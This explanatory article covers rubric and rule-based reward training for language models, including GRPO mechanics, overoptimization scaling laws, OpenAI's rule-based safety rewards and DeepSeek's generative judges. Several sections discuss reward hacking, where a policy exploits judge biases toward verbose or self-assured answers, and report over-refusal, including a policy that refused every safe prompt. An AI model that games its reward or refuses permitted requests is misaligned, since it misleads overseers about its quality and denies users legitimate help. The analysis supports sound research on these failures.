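# What published rubric and rule-based reward training shows about long optimization

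## Rubric rewards and the question of long training

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains a language model, called the policy, by having a second language model grade each of its responses against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. The grade becomes the training reward, or rubric reward. The grading model is called the judge, though papers also call it a grader, a verifier or a critic. Laboratories use the method mostly where no answer key exists, as with medical advice, long essays or the tone of a refusal.

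An older method takes its reward from a neural network trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. A policy trained long enough against such a network can keep gaining score while its responses get worse. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, describes its rubrics as giving a "stable, generalizable training signal". In later rubric runs, however, performance has risen and then fallen, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). These findings need not conflict, because a short run, or one in which something else keeps the policy near its starting point, can look stable under a reward that would fail later.

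### How a score changes a model

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and sampling one. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities in a loop. The model being trained, called the policy, samples responses to a batch of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number, and an optimizer changes the policy's weights to make the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely and those of low-scoring responses less likely. Each update is one training step, after which the updated policy samples again.

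Raw scores are a poor basis for the update because a score of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard prompt and bad on an easy one. The usual algorithms first convert each score into an advantage, which is how much better the response scored than expected. They differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score.

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, trains a second network, the value function, to predict future reward. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO makes several passes over each batch of samples before drawing new ones, which gets more use from each sample but risks very large updates. It therefore clips the update. Once the probability of an action has moved by more than a set fraction, such as 20 percent, from its value when the sample was drawn, moving it further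 in the rewarded direction no longer improves the training objective.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. GRPO drops PPO's value function, which is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The policy instead writes a group of responses to each prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), and the advantage of each response is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response receives the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, and its standard form adds a penalty on the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually the model from which training began. KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over responses the policy now writes,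 of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference.

### Three sources of reward

This machinery does not depend on where the score comes from. In the older method, the score comes from a learned preference model. People compare pairs of responses, a network learns to predict their choices, and the single number it outputs serves as the reward. Gunjal and colleagues argue that such models overfit to superficial features like response length and formatting quirks.

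A verifiable reward comes from a check with a definite answer, such as whether code passes its unit tests or whether a final number matches the known result. The reward is 1 or 0 and does not depend on a judgment of style.

A rubric reward falls between the two, since it needs a judge, but the judge answers narrow questions. A generative reward model is similar. It writes a critique of the response and bases its score on that text, with or without a fixed rubric. The phrase "rule-based reward" has two meanings. OpenAI uses it for rewards built from yes-or-no statements that a model grades, but elsewhere it often means a check by code, such as the "rule-based verifier" that scores mathematics answers in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026).

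The generic formula, in the form Gunjal and colleagues give, is a weighted average. A rubric has k criteria. Criterion j has a weight wⱼ, and the judge's verdict cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

With a single criterion whose verdict comes from an exact check, this reduces to a verifiable reward.

Their weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall, which they phrase positively so that avoiding the error earns the credit. Take an invented prompt from someone on a blood thinner who asks about ibuprofen. The essential criterion is a warning about bleeding, the important one is advice to ask a pharmacist, the optional one is a mention of paracetamol, and the pitfall criterion is that the response avoids telling the person to stop the blood thinner. The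 weights sum to 2.9. Four sampled responses might come out like this:

| Response | Criteria met | Rubric reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | bleeding, pharmacist, pitfall avoided | 2.6 / 2.9 = 0.90 | +1.27 |
| B | bleeding, pharmacist, paracetamol | 2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69 | +0.22 |
| C | bleeding, pitfall avoided | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 | +0.04 |
| D | pharmacist, paracetamol | 1.0 / 2.9 = 0.34 | −1.53 |

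The group's mean reward is 0.65 and its standard deviation is 0.20. Response B tells a patient to stop a blood thinner, but the update still makes that response more likely because its scores on the other criteria make up for the error and the other responses scored lower on average. With any weighted sum, good scores on some criteria can offset a failure on another unless the failed criterion's weight is large enough to dominate.

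Dividing by the standard deviation may also amplify the judge's mistakes more as training goes on. If nearly every response meets nearly every criterion after many steps, the differences left within a group are small, and a larger share of them may be mistakes by the judge. GRPO scales these differences back up to full size.

### What Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured

Training maximizes a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality people want. Overoptimization occurs when training goes so far that true quality stalls or falls while the proxy reward still rises. It is caused by reward hacking, in which the model earns proxy reward in ways that do not produce the desired quality.

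Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the shape of the decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people rate every checkpoint would have cost too much, so the three OpenAI researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then used PPO to train a policy with 1.2 billion parameters to raise a proxy's score. The gold model also scored the policy's responses, but those scores were not used to train the policy.

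The gold score rose, peaked and fell. Plotted against training steps the curves would have been hard to compare, so the paper plots them against the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, which it calls the distance d. For reinforcement learning the fitted curve is

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, the logarithm is natural, and a and b are constants fitted to each setting. (The paper writes them α and β.) Roughly, a gives the early rate of improvement and b the drag that grows with distance. The form cannot be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite, as Gao and colleagues point out themselves.

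The slope of the curve, a − b log d − b, reaches zero where log d = a/b − 1, and the gain at that peak is b times d. With invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at log d = 1.5, where d is about 4.5, the KL divergence is about 20, and the gain is about 1.8. The gain falls back to zero at a d of about 12.2, where the KL divergence is about 148.

The formula's curve is nearly flat around its peak. At one and a half times the peak distance, the policy still has 89 percent of its best gain, and at twice the peak distance it has 61 percent. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the step count, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A run 50 percent longer than ideal would therefore lose about a tenth of its best gain, which ordinary evaluation noise could hide.

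A better proxy also moves the peak much further out. For reinforcement learning, the paper could use the same value of a for reward models of every size, while b shrank as the models grew. In the invented example, cutting b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to about 106. The formula still includes a decline, but it may start further out than a typical run goes. A curve that shows no decline during a run is therefore only weak evidence that longer training wouldn't produce one.

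*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the same functional form to methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's comparisons to measure quality. These results all concern learned preferences. The fitted constants do not transfer to a judge with a rubric, and the functional form may not either.

### Why a rubric might hold up, and why it might not

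*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a rubric by four properties: its criteria are written in natural language, explicitly organized, divided into independent units, and open to independent, reproducible checks. A learned preference model has none of these properties. It returns one number, which can include a hidden preference for long answers that nobody chose. A rubric gives credit for length only if someone wrote a criterion about it.

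Gao and colleagues distinguish noise in the proxy from its failure on responses unlike its training data. If the proxy were the true score plus well-behaved independent noise, optimization would waste some effort on the noise, but true quality would still rise. They attribute the actual decline mostly to the policy drifting towards unfamiliar responses, where the reward model's scores no longer track quality. A large general-purpose judge is trained on far more kinds of text than a small network fitted to one set of comparisons, and where each prompt has its own rubric, no single trick of content satisfies them all. These differences could plausibly also let the policy move further from its starting point before true quality falls.

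However, the criteria for a prompt usually stay the same throughout training, so whatever they leave out goes unrewarded every time. In the blood-thinner example, a three-page response with an invented dosage could meet all four criteria and score 1.0. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this failure from judge error, since even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward a response that has become less accurate, less relevant or less concise in ways the rubric does not mention.

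The judge can also err, and the same judge scores the responses to every prompt. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The bias includes favouring responses that are verbose or that claim to be correct. Noise tends to average out over many samples, but the policy can raise the bias term across thousands of different rubrics at once. This weakens the point about tricks, because a trick of presentation only has to work on the judge, while a trick of content has to fit each rubric separately.

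Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, partly answer how much improvement a fixed set of preference data can support. They prove in a simplified model that the gain grows at most with the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Past a certain KL divergence, then, moving further doesn't raise the limit on the gain. Their experiments closely fit the predicted dependence on data, although they selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy. A rubric has no obvious counterpart to the number of comparisons, but it does contain a finite amount of information about what a good response is. I see no reason in the theory why writing that information as criteria should remove the limit altogether.

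### What holds a policy in place

An anchor is anything that limits the policy's drift or ties its reward to something other than the rubric. The best known is the KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* adds it to the training loss with a coefficient of 0.04, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* leaves it out, so a run described as GRPO may or may not have one. Clipping is a weaker anchor because it restrains each update only relative to a recent version of the policy, and many small updates can still move the policy far from its starting point. A second reward, such as a unit test or a learned preference model, is also an anchor because responses that score well only with the rubric judge lose reward on the other measure. A low learning rate or a short schedule has much the same effect as a penalty.

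Gao and colleagues tested how the KL penalty affects the gold score. In their setting, the score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the size of the penalty. A larger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, which they compare to early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it also holds for rubrics, a flat quality curve under a strong penalty mainly shows that the policy stopped moving.

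Another remedy is to renew the reward during training. *DeepSeekMath* tried this over two rounds, retraining its reward model on fresh samples from the policy and then resetting the reference model to the current policy. After such a reset, the penalty measures distance from the new reference, so a low KL no longer means the policy is close to the original model. Gao and colleagues calculate that if a and b stayed constant and the distances added up, k equal rounds would give a gain of d(a − b log d + b log k), which peaks at k times the single-round distance. They did not test this, and expect it to break down when the rounds become very short.

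### Why step counts do not compare

Reports usually give the length of a run in steps, which is hard to interpret without other details. *DeepSeekMath* used a batch size of 1,024 and about 144,000 questions. One pass over the data takes about 141 steps if the batch size counts questions, but 9,000 if it counts responses, because at 64 responses per question each step covers only 16 questions. Gunjal and colleagues used a batch size of 96 and about 20,000 prompts per domain, so a pass takes about 208 steps if the batch size counts prompts. In PPO, "step" is also ambiguous because one round of sampling can be used for several updates, and a paper may call either the round or a single update a step.

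Learning rates also differ. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.000001 and *Rubrics as Rewards* used 0.000005. The models differ too, and Gao and colleagues found that after the same number of steps, a policy with 6 billion parameters had moved less in KL divergence than one with 1.2 billion. However, the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same divergence.

Passes over the data are a better unit for rubric training because they count how often the policy has trained on the same prompts and criteria. KL divergence is a better measure still of how far the policy has moved, but a policy can drift in ways that don't affect any score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. KL divergence also grows at very different rates under different optimization methods, so a figure from best-of-n sampling is not comparable with one from reinforcement learning. Even between two reinforcement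 learning runs, a per-token value and a per-response value differ by a factor of roughly the response length.

### What to ask of a training run

Describing the length of a run therefore takes several numbers: steps, batch size, responses per prompt, passes over the data and, where the researchers recorded it, KL divergence. The anchors also matter, because a run with a KL penalty and a verifiable reward alongside the rubric cannot show what the rubric would have done alone.

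The training judge is the model whose verdicts the policy trains on. Its scores should rise if training works at all, so evidence about quality has to come from an outside judge that never supplies reward. This judge may be another model, a panel or a group of people, and it may be only partly independent. For example, a stronger model that grades with the same rubrics can catch the training judge's mistakes and still miss everything the rubrics leave out.

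The last question is whether the researchers measured quality throughout training or only at the end. A final score above the starting score is equally consistent with a policy that is still improving and one that peaked halfway through and has declined since. A run counts as long here if training and outside measurement both continue far enough that quality could have peaked and fallen. On Gao and colleagues' fitted curve, that means continuing well past the flat top, to perhaps twice the distance at which the score peaked.

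## OpenAI's rule-based rewards for safety behaviour

OpenAI was already using rubric rewards when it trained GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes "rule-based reward models", which were GPT-4 classifiers that graded GPT-4's responses during its reinforcement learning. Each classifier received a response, sometimes the prompt, and a human-written multiple-choice rubric. The choices might be a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, a response with disallowed content, and a safe answer. OpenAI rewarded refusals of harmful requests and answers to prompts it knew to be safe.

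These classifiers supplemented a learned preference model because, where the instructions to human labellers were vague, the trained model sometimes gave advice on committing crimes and sometimes refused harmless requests. After all its safety work, OpenAI found its model 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. That figure reflects several changes at once, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the classifiers alone.

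A year later, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) described a more detailed version of the method and compared it with training on human safety data. The largest models in the paper were about the size of GPT-4, so the results are outdated as a guide to what current models can do. They still matter here because OpenAI later cited the method as part of its regular safety training.

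### From a written policy to a reward

The method starts with two documents. A content policy sorts requests by subject, which in these experiments meant erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Within each subject it separates unsafe requests from safe ones that touch on the same material, such as a request to classify a hateful sentence. A behaviour policy then assigns one of three response types to each category:

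- A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, with nothing added.
- A soft refusal, used for self-harm, acknowledges the person's emotional state and gently encourages them to seek help, but declines to give methods.
- Comply means that the model should simply answer.

Mu and colleagues broke these policies down into 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response. One states that the response contains a short apology, another that it criticizes the user's values, and another that it gives a complete and accurate answer. Each proposition functions as a rubric criterion. They kept the propositions narrow because, in their experience, language models were more accurate at checking one specific point than at rating a response against a long policy.

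The judge was a language model that OpenAI had fine-tuned only to be helpful, which labelled disallowed content more precisely. For each proposition, it received a description and a few examples and was told to answer only "yes" or "no". The method converts the probabilities the judge gives those two words into a number between 0 and 1 for each proposition, called a feature. Five more features estimate whether the response as a whole is ideal, acceptable with flaws of style, unacceptable, illogical or disallowed. The method calculates these by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions and rescaling the results across the five classes. Hard refusals have 20 features in total, soft refusals 23 and comply responses 18.

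The reward is a linear sum:

total reward = R + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Here R is the score from a helpfulness reward model trained on comparisons that contained no unsafe requests. Each φ is a feature, and each w is its weight. The weighted features together form the rule-based reward. A fitting procedure sets the weights, which can be negative.

The fitting needs responses whose correct order is already known. For each safety prompt, a model wrote four. A prompt that called for a hard refusal might get one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and one response with the disallowed content. The procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce a hinge loss, which for each pair of responses is

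max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better one)

The loss for a pair is zero once the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 weights. OpenAI also used the perfect responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

### An invented refusal

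Suppose someone asks how to break into a neighbour's house, which calls for a hard refusal. A simplified example with invented numbers could score the response on four propositions, weighted +0.6 for an apology, +0.8 for a statement of inability to help, −0.9 for judgmental language and −1.5 for disallowed content.

| Response | Apology | Inability | Judgmental | Disallowed | Helpfulness score | Rule-based reward | Total |
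|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology and refusal | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.32 | 1.52 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| Instructions for the break-in | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.40 | −1.45 | −0.05 |

The helpfulness model alone would rank the break-in instructions first. The total puts all three responses in the right order, and the short refusal leads both others by more than 1. But the lecture leads the instructions by only 0.55, so that pair still has a loss of 0.45. Changing the weight on disallowed content from −1.5 to −2.0 widens the gap to just over 1 and removes the loss.

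After that, making the weights larger doesn't reduce the hinge loss. The rule-based reward therefore tends to be only about as strong as it must be to correct the helpfulness model, and the helpfulness model keeps its influence on everything else. The rule-based reward is also capped, since no feature can exceed 1. In this example its maximum is 1.4, and the short refusal already earns 1.32, so a policy that has learned this reply can gain at most 0.08 more from the rules, however long training goes on. A reward for essays would usually leave room for improvement for longer.

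### The judge's accuracy

Mu and colleagues automatically gathered and labelled about 6,700 safety prompts. They labelled only 518 responses by hand, proposition by proposition, and used those labels to tune the judge's prompts. They also tested judges of four sizes on those 518 responses. The smallest three used roughly 0.001, 0.1 and 0.5 percent of the training compute of the largest. The ranking errors below come from the separate synthetic responses and give the share of comparisons with an ideal response in which the combined reward ranked a worse response above the ideal one.

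| Judge size | Mean accuracy on propositions | Ranking errors, comply | Ranking errors, soft refusal | Ranking errors, hard refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.78% | 32.67% | 23.23% | 5.18% |
| Small | 68.05% | 17.33% | 3.54% | 0.85% |
| Medium | 74.84% | 5.43% | 1.01% | 0.57% |
| Large | 93.63% | 1.52% | 0.51% | 0.28% |

The averages hide some very lopsided errors. The medium judge was right only 29 percent of the time about whether a response stated an inability to comply, while the small judge was right 94 percent of the time. On a yes-or-no question, 29 percent is much worse than guessing, so the mistakes must mostly have gone in one direction. Fitted weights may partly correct for this, since a feature that is consistently wrong can take a weight of the opposite sign. That could explain why the smallest judge produced so few ranking errors on hard refusals. The correction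 works only if the judge makes the same mistakes on the policy's responses as on the synthetic ones, so it may fail if the policy drifts far enough.

Even the large judge was least accurate, at 83 percent, when judging whether a response was a complete and accurate answer. It reached 99.6 percent on threatening language. Propositions about surface features of a refusal therefore raise the 93.63 percent average considerably. The average may also be somewhat too high because the researchers measured accuracy on the set they had used to tune the prompts.

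### Results from human and automated evaluation

The main experiment compared three models, all trained with PPO. The helpful-only model had no safety data. The second also learned from human safety data, for which annotators familiar with OpenAI's safety policies rated four responses to each safety prompt. The third used rule-based rewards. Researchers from the team then graded responses in random order without knowing which model had written them. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of public chatbot conversations, and XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but often aren't, such as how to kill a Python process. The researchers labelled 283 of the prompts as deserving an answer and 70 as deserving a hard refusal.

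| Measure | Helpful-only | Human safety data | Rule-based rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluators: not unsafe | 93.64% | 100.00% | 97.27% |
| Human evaluators: not over-refusing | 98.13% | 84.70% | 97.01% |
| Human evaluators: F1 | 95.8 | 91.7 | 97.1 |
| Internal evaluation with the training propositions: F1 | 92.1 | 91.1 | 94.4 |
| WildChat, training propositions: not unsafe | 69.34% | 99.82% | 96.03% |
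| WildChat, Llama Guard 2: not unsafe | 85.67% | 98.76% | 95.19% |
| XSTest, GPT-4 as judge: not over-refusing | 100.0% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it falls when either one is low. In the human evaluation, the policy trained with human safety data never produced unsafe content, but it refused about 15 percent of the requests it should have answered. The policy trained with rule-based rewards was slightly less safe but avoided most of those refusals. It beat the human-data policy by 5.4 points of F1, well outside the standard errors. It beat the helpful-only policy by 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so that difference could be chance. The safety gain over the helpful-only policy is clearer on the 790 unsafe WildChat prompts.

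The internal evaluation used new prompts and skipped the fitted weights, but it relied on the same propositions as training and could repeat the training judge's errors. The human evaluation, GPT-4's verdicts on XSTest, and Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2 did not depend on those propositions. If the rule-based policy had learned to exploit the training judge's errors, its responses should be rated safe more often under the propositions than by Llama Guard. They were rated safe 96 percent of the time under the propositions and 95 percent by Llama Guard. The helpful-only policy's rates differed much more, at 69 and 86 percent, perhaps because Llama Guard classes as safe some content that OpenAI's policy forbids. There is therefore no sign that the rule-based policy was exploiting the judge on safety at this length of training.

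Four standard benchmarks tested whether the policies had lost general ability:

| Benchmark | Helpful-only | Human safety data | Rule-based rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 75.9% | 75.6% | 74.4% |
| Lambada (predicting a passage's last word) | 90.9% | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| HellaSwag (everyday inference) | 94.0% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 38.5% | 39.8% | 38.8% |

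The rule-based policy scored 1.5 points below the helpful-only policy on MMLU, and 1.9 points below the policy with human safety data on Lambada, the largest gap in the table. The individual scores have standard errors of 0.8 to 2 points, so these gaps could be chance. The benchmarks rule out a large loss of knowledge, but they are weak evidence of how good the policy's ordinary answers were. The refusal measures don't assess answer quality, because a poor answer to a safe question still counts as not refusing.

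### When the learned reward failed

The human-data policy in the tables was a second attempt. The first refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set, and so scored perfectly on safety. Mu and colleagues traced the failure to their comparison data. Only a third of the safe prompts came with a refusal marked as a bad response, and across the data good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one. The learned reward model scored refusals of safe requests almost as high as helpful answers. Human safety data made up about 1 percent of that model's training comparisons, yet it was enough to cause the failure. They fixed it by adding refusals as bad examples and training again.

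*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* argues that rule-based rewards avoid the problem because no intermediate model has to learn the instructions from examples. If the policy refuses a safe request during training, the judge detects the refusal and the reward falls at once. This is a good argument for checking rules directly, and probably the paper's best support for preferring rule-based rewards to a learned one. But the problem came from a gap in the data. The failed reward model was wrong about refusals before policy training began, and a similar gap in a set of propositions would do similar damage. The episode therefore doesn't show how either kind of reward behaves as training gets longer.

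### What changed when parts were removed

Mu and colleagues ran most of their variations on a medium-sized policy, and used the large judge except when they were varying the judge. As judge size increased, safety stayed about constant and over-refusal fell, while refusal style first worsened and then improved. With the smallest judges, the policy mostly learned to refuse, and its refusals were in good style. With mid-sized judges it refused less often but in worse style, and with the largest judge it did well on both over-refusal and style.

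The runs that come closest to a test of training length varied the share of safety prompts the policy saw. Safety rose as the share approached 100 percent, refusal style improved the most, and over-refusal rose slightly. The largest share was 100 percent, which is one pass through the prompts. The upward trend suggests that safety hadn't peaked by then, and the small rise in over-refusal might grow with more training. Each result comes from the end of a separate run, so the results don't follow any one policy through training.

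Other variations weakened something that held the policy in place. The figures below are for the medium policy on the internal evaluation. (The appendix table seems to have its two main column headings swapped for these rows, so the figures follow the paper's description of the results.)

| Variation | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | Ideal refusal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule-based run | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
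| No helpfulness reward on safety prompts | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% |
| No supervised examples of ideal responses | 95.8% | 88.8% | 61.7% |
| Hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| The same weights multiplied by ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

Removing the helpfulness reward on safety prompts had a modest effect. However, the helpfulness model still supplied the reward on every other prompt, so a policy that began to write badly in general would have lost reward there. This weakens the result as evidence that the rules can work alone.

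The run without supervised examples tells us more about what happens when the reward has to change a model a lot. Before reinforcement learning, the helpful-only starting model avoided unsafe content on 71.1 percent of the evaluation, against 89.7 percent for the model trained on the ideal responses, so nearly all the improvement had to come from the reward. The resulting policy was slightly safer than the one from the standard run but over-refused more often. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten also raised both safety and over-refusal. Mu and colleagues call this setting "overoptimized", referring to the strength of the reward rather than the length of training. In both cases, relying more on the rules made the policy refuse too much, and the balance of the standard recipe seems to depend partly on its other components.

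The balance between safety and over-refusal also depended on the mix of prompts. A higher ratio of hard-refusal prompts to safe ones made the policy safer but also more prone to over-refuse. Soft refusals were poor under the default mix and improved when the researchers included more prompts that called for them.

### The length of the runs

The policy saw each safety prompt once in the main runs. The appendix lists 5,871 safety prompts for training and 880 held out. The training prompts would fill about 61 batches of 96, the batch size Gunjal and colleagues used. The actual runs also included an unstated number of ordinary prompts, so they probably took more training steps than that.

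Training made only a single pass over the prompts, but it reused the same criteria many times. When each prompt has its own rubric, one pass applies each rubric to only one prompt. Here the judge applied the same 15 hard-refusal propositions to about 2,500 prompts. The policy therefore had many chances to find a trick that worked on all of them, but the outside checks suggest that it hadn't found a serious one by the end of the run.

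We would need a plot of quality or reward over training to see whether it would have found one later, and the paper has none. Mu and colleagues also don't report the number of PPO steps or the KL coefficient. The appendix mentions 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, but these were for fitting the weights. They averaged their scores over five checkpoints near the end of PPO because results after reinforcement learning vary a great deal. This makes the final figures more reliable, but it leaves out any earlier peak and hides any trend among the five.

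The NeurIPS version of Mu and colleagues' paper adds only a hypothetical estimate of compute. They estimate that supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would together take at most 80 days on one A100 GPU. They withheld the actual compute and the policy-training code as confidential. The accompanying release, OpenAI's *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024), contains the hand-labelled responses, the program that fits the weights and some synthetic examples to run it on. Readers could use these files to check how the reward was constructed, but not how the reinforcement learning progressed.

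The run probably still used a KL penalty, since the helpful-only baseline followed a procedure similar to OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT work, which used one. Together with the helpfulness reward, the supervised start and the single pass, that would make four constraints on the policy. The results are therefore good evidence that rule-based rewards work in a short, well-constrained run, but they don't show what the same rewards would do over a long one.

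### Production use and later safety training

OpenAI's claims about its products go beyond its published experiments. In its announcement of the method, *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI wrote that it had used these rewards in its safety training since GPT-4's launch, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to keep using them. This claim must cover more than one version of the technique, because the multiple-choice classifiers used for GPT-4 differ considerably from the fitted propositions of 2024.

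Several years of use would suggest that the method is practical, but they don't amount to one long training run. Mu and colleagues describe OpenAI periodically fine-tuning a pretrained model in production to match an updated policy. Each round lets developers change the rules, replace the judge or stop early if behaviour gets worse. In the announcement, OpenAI also recommends combining the rules with human feedback on subjective tasks such as essay writing, where clear rules are harder to write. Even where OpenAI was most confident in the method, it presented it as one part of a larger reward.

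OpenAI later developed a different approach, *Deliberative alignment*, for its o-series reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. It starts with a model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. Developers put the relevant safety specification in the prompt, collect responses whose reasoning refers to it, and then remove the specification from the prompt. Training on these examples teaches the model to recall the rules without being shown them. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model using scores from a judge model that is given the safety specifications. The method doesn't require people to label the model's responses.

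The judge's task has therefore changed since 2024. Mu and colleagues split their policy into small statements because the models of the time were less accurate when given a whole policy, whereas the later judge works from the specifications themselves. OpenAI describes the reinforcement learning in this method as high-compute. That may mean many more updates than a single pass over a few thousand prompts, but it could equally mean longer chains of thought or more samples per prompt, so the number of steps can't be inferred from it. OpenAI reports that the trained models follow the specifications very precisely, but this result covers only the end of training.

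## DeepSeek's generative reward models

OpenAI's researchers wrote their propositions by hand, which was practical because they only had to cover safety behaviour. Covering every kind of request would take far more work, so researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University trained a judge model to write its own criteria. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the result, DeepSeek-GRM (generative reward model). It has 27 billion parameters and started from Gemma 2, an open model from Google.

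### How the judge reaches a score

The judge receives a conversation and one or more responses to it. Its prompt lists four standing criteria (instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance) and asks it to add others that suit the request, with weights. Liu and colleagues call these criteria "principles". The judge then writes a critique of the responses and ends with a line giving each one a whole-number score from 1 to 10, which is used as its reward.

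In one example, a student asked for an expansive review of behavioural neuroscience, with analogies. The judge chose four principles: depth of the analogies and coverage of the core material, weighted 30 percent each, and clarity and engagement, weighted 20 percent each. It then scored the two responses 8 and 9, in agreement with the label.

This design is "pointwise" because it gives each response its own score, whereas a pairwise judge compares two responses and only picks the better one. An ordinary learned reward model always gives the same response the same score, so running it again adds no information. A generative judge can write different principles and reach different scores each time it runs, so the scores from several runs can be combined by voting.

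The scores differ from the weighted averages in *Rubrics as Rewards* in two ways. First, the judge generates weights for its criteria and then an overall score, but no formula computes the score from the weights, so it may not follow from them. Second, the judge generates its principles after it receives the responses. This avoids one weakness of a fixed rubric, which is that any quality it omits goes unrewarded throughout training. But it could also let a policy influence the criteria used to grade it, for instance by conspicuously displaying a quality that the judge then rewards.

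The standing criteria may also favour long answers. The prompt gives a very brief response 1 or 2 points for level of detail, whatever the request. The relevance criterion penalises unnecessary material, so it may partly offset this effect.

### Do written principles help?

Before training the judge, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles improve verdicts. Four times for each example, GPT-4o wrote principles and used them to score the responses. The researchers kept the principles that led to the correct verdict. They then compared judges that had no principles, judges that wrote their own, and judges that received the filtered set. The figures below are the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred the response labelled as better. Chat Hard contains difficult conversational comparisons, and IFEval contains instructions that code can check.

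| Judge | Principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Self-generated | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Self-generated | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles but gained 1.7 points on Chat Hard from the filtered ones. Some of that improvement came from the correct answers, which were used to filter the principles. The test shows that the choice of criteria can change a verdict, but not that a judge can find good criteria without labels to check them against.

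DeepSeek-GRM seems to have learned during training to do part of what the filter did. When GPT-4o used principles written by the trained model, it scored 78.1 on Chat Hard and 58.3 on IFEval, slightly higher than with the filtered set.

### Self-Principled Critique Tuning

Liu and colleagues call their training method Self-Principled Critique Tuning. It has two stages.

The first stage, rejective fine-tuning, teaches the format. An older DeepSeek model wrote three judgements for each labelled example. The researchers discarded the wrong judgements, along with any example on which all three were right, because it was too easy. The older model rarely got some of the harder examples right, so the researchers also collected "hinted" judgements, for which the prompt revealed the preferred response. The critiques in these judgements sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks, presumably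 because the prompt had already given the answer. The stage used 186,000 accepted judgements and about 1.07 million general instruction examples.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, and the model in training is the judge itself. The reward for each judgement is

- +1 if the response labelled best receives a strictly higher score than every other response
- −1 otherwise

When an example has only one response, its label is 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, and the judge gets +1 if it outputs exactly that number.

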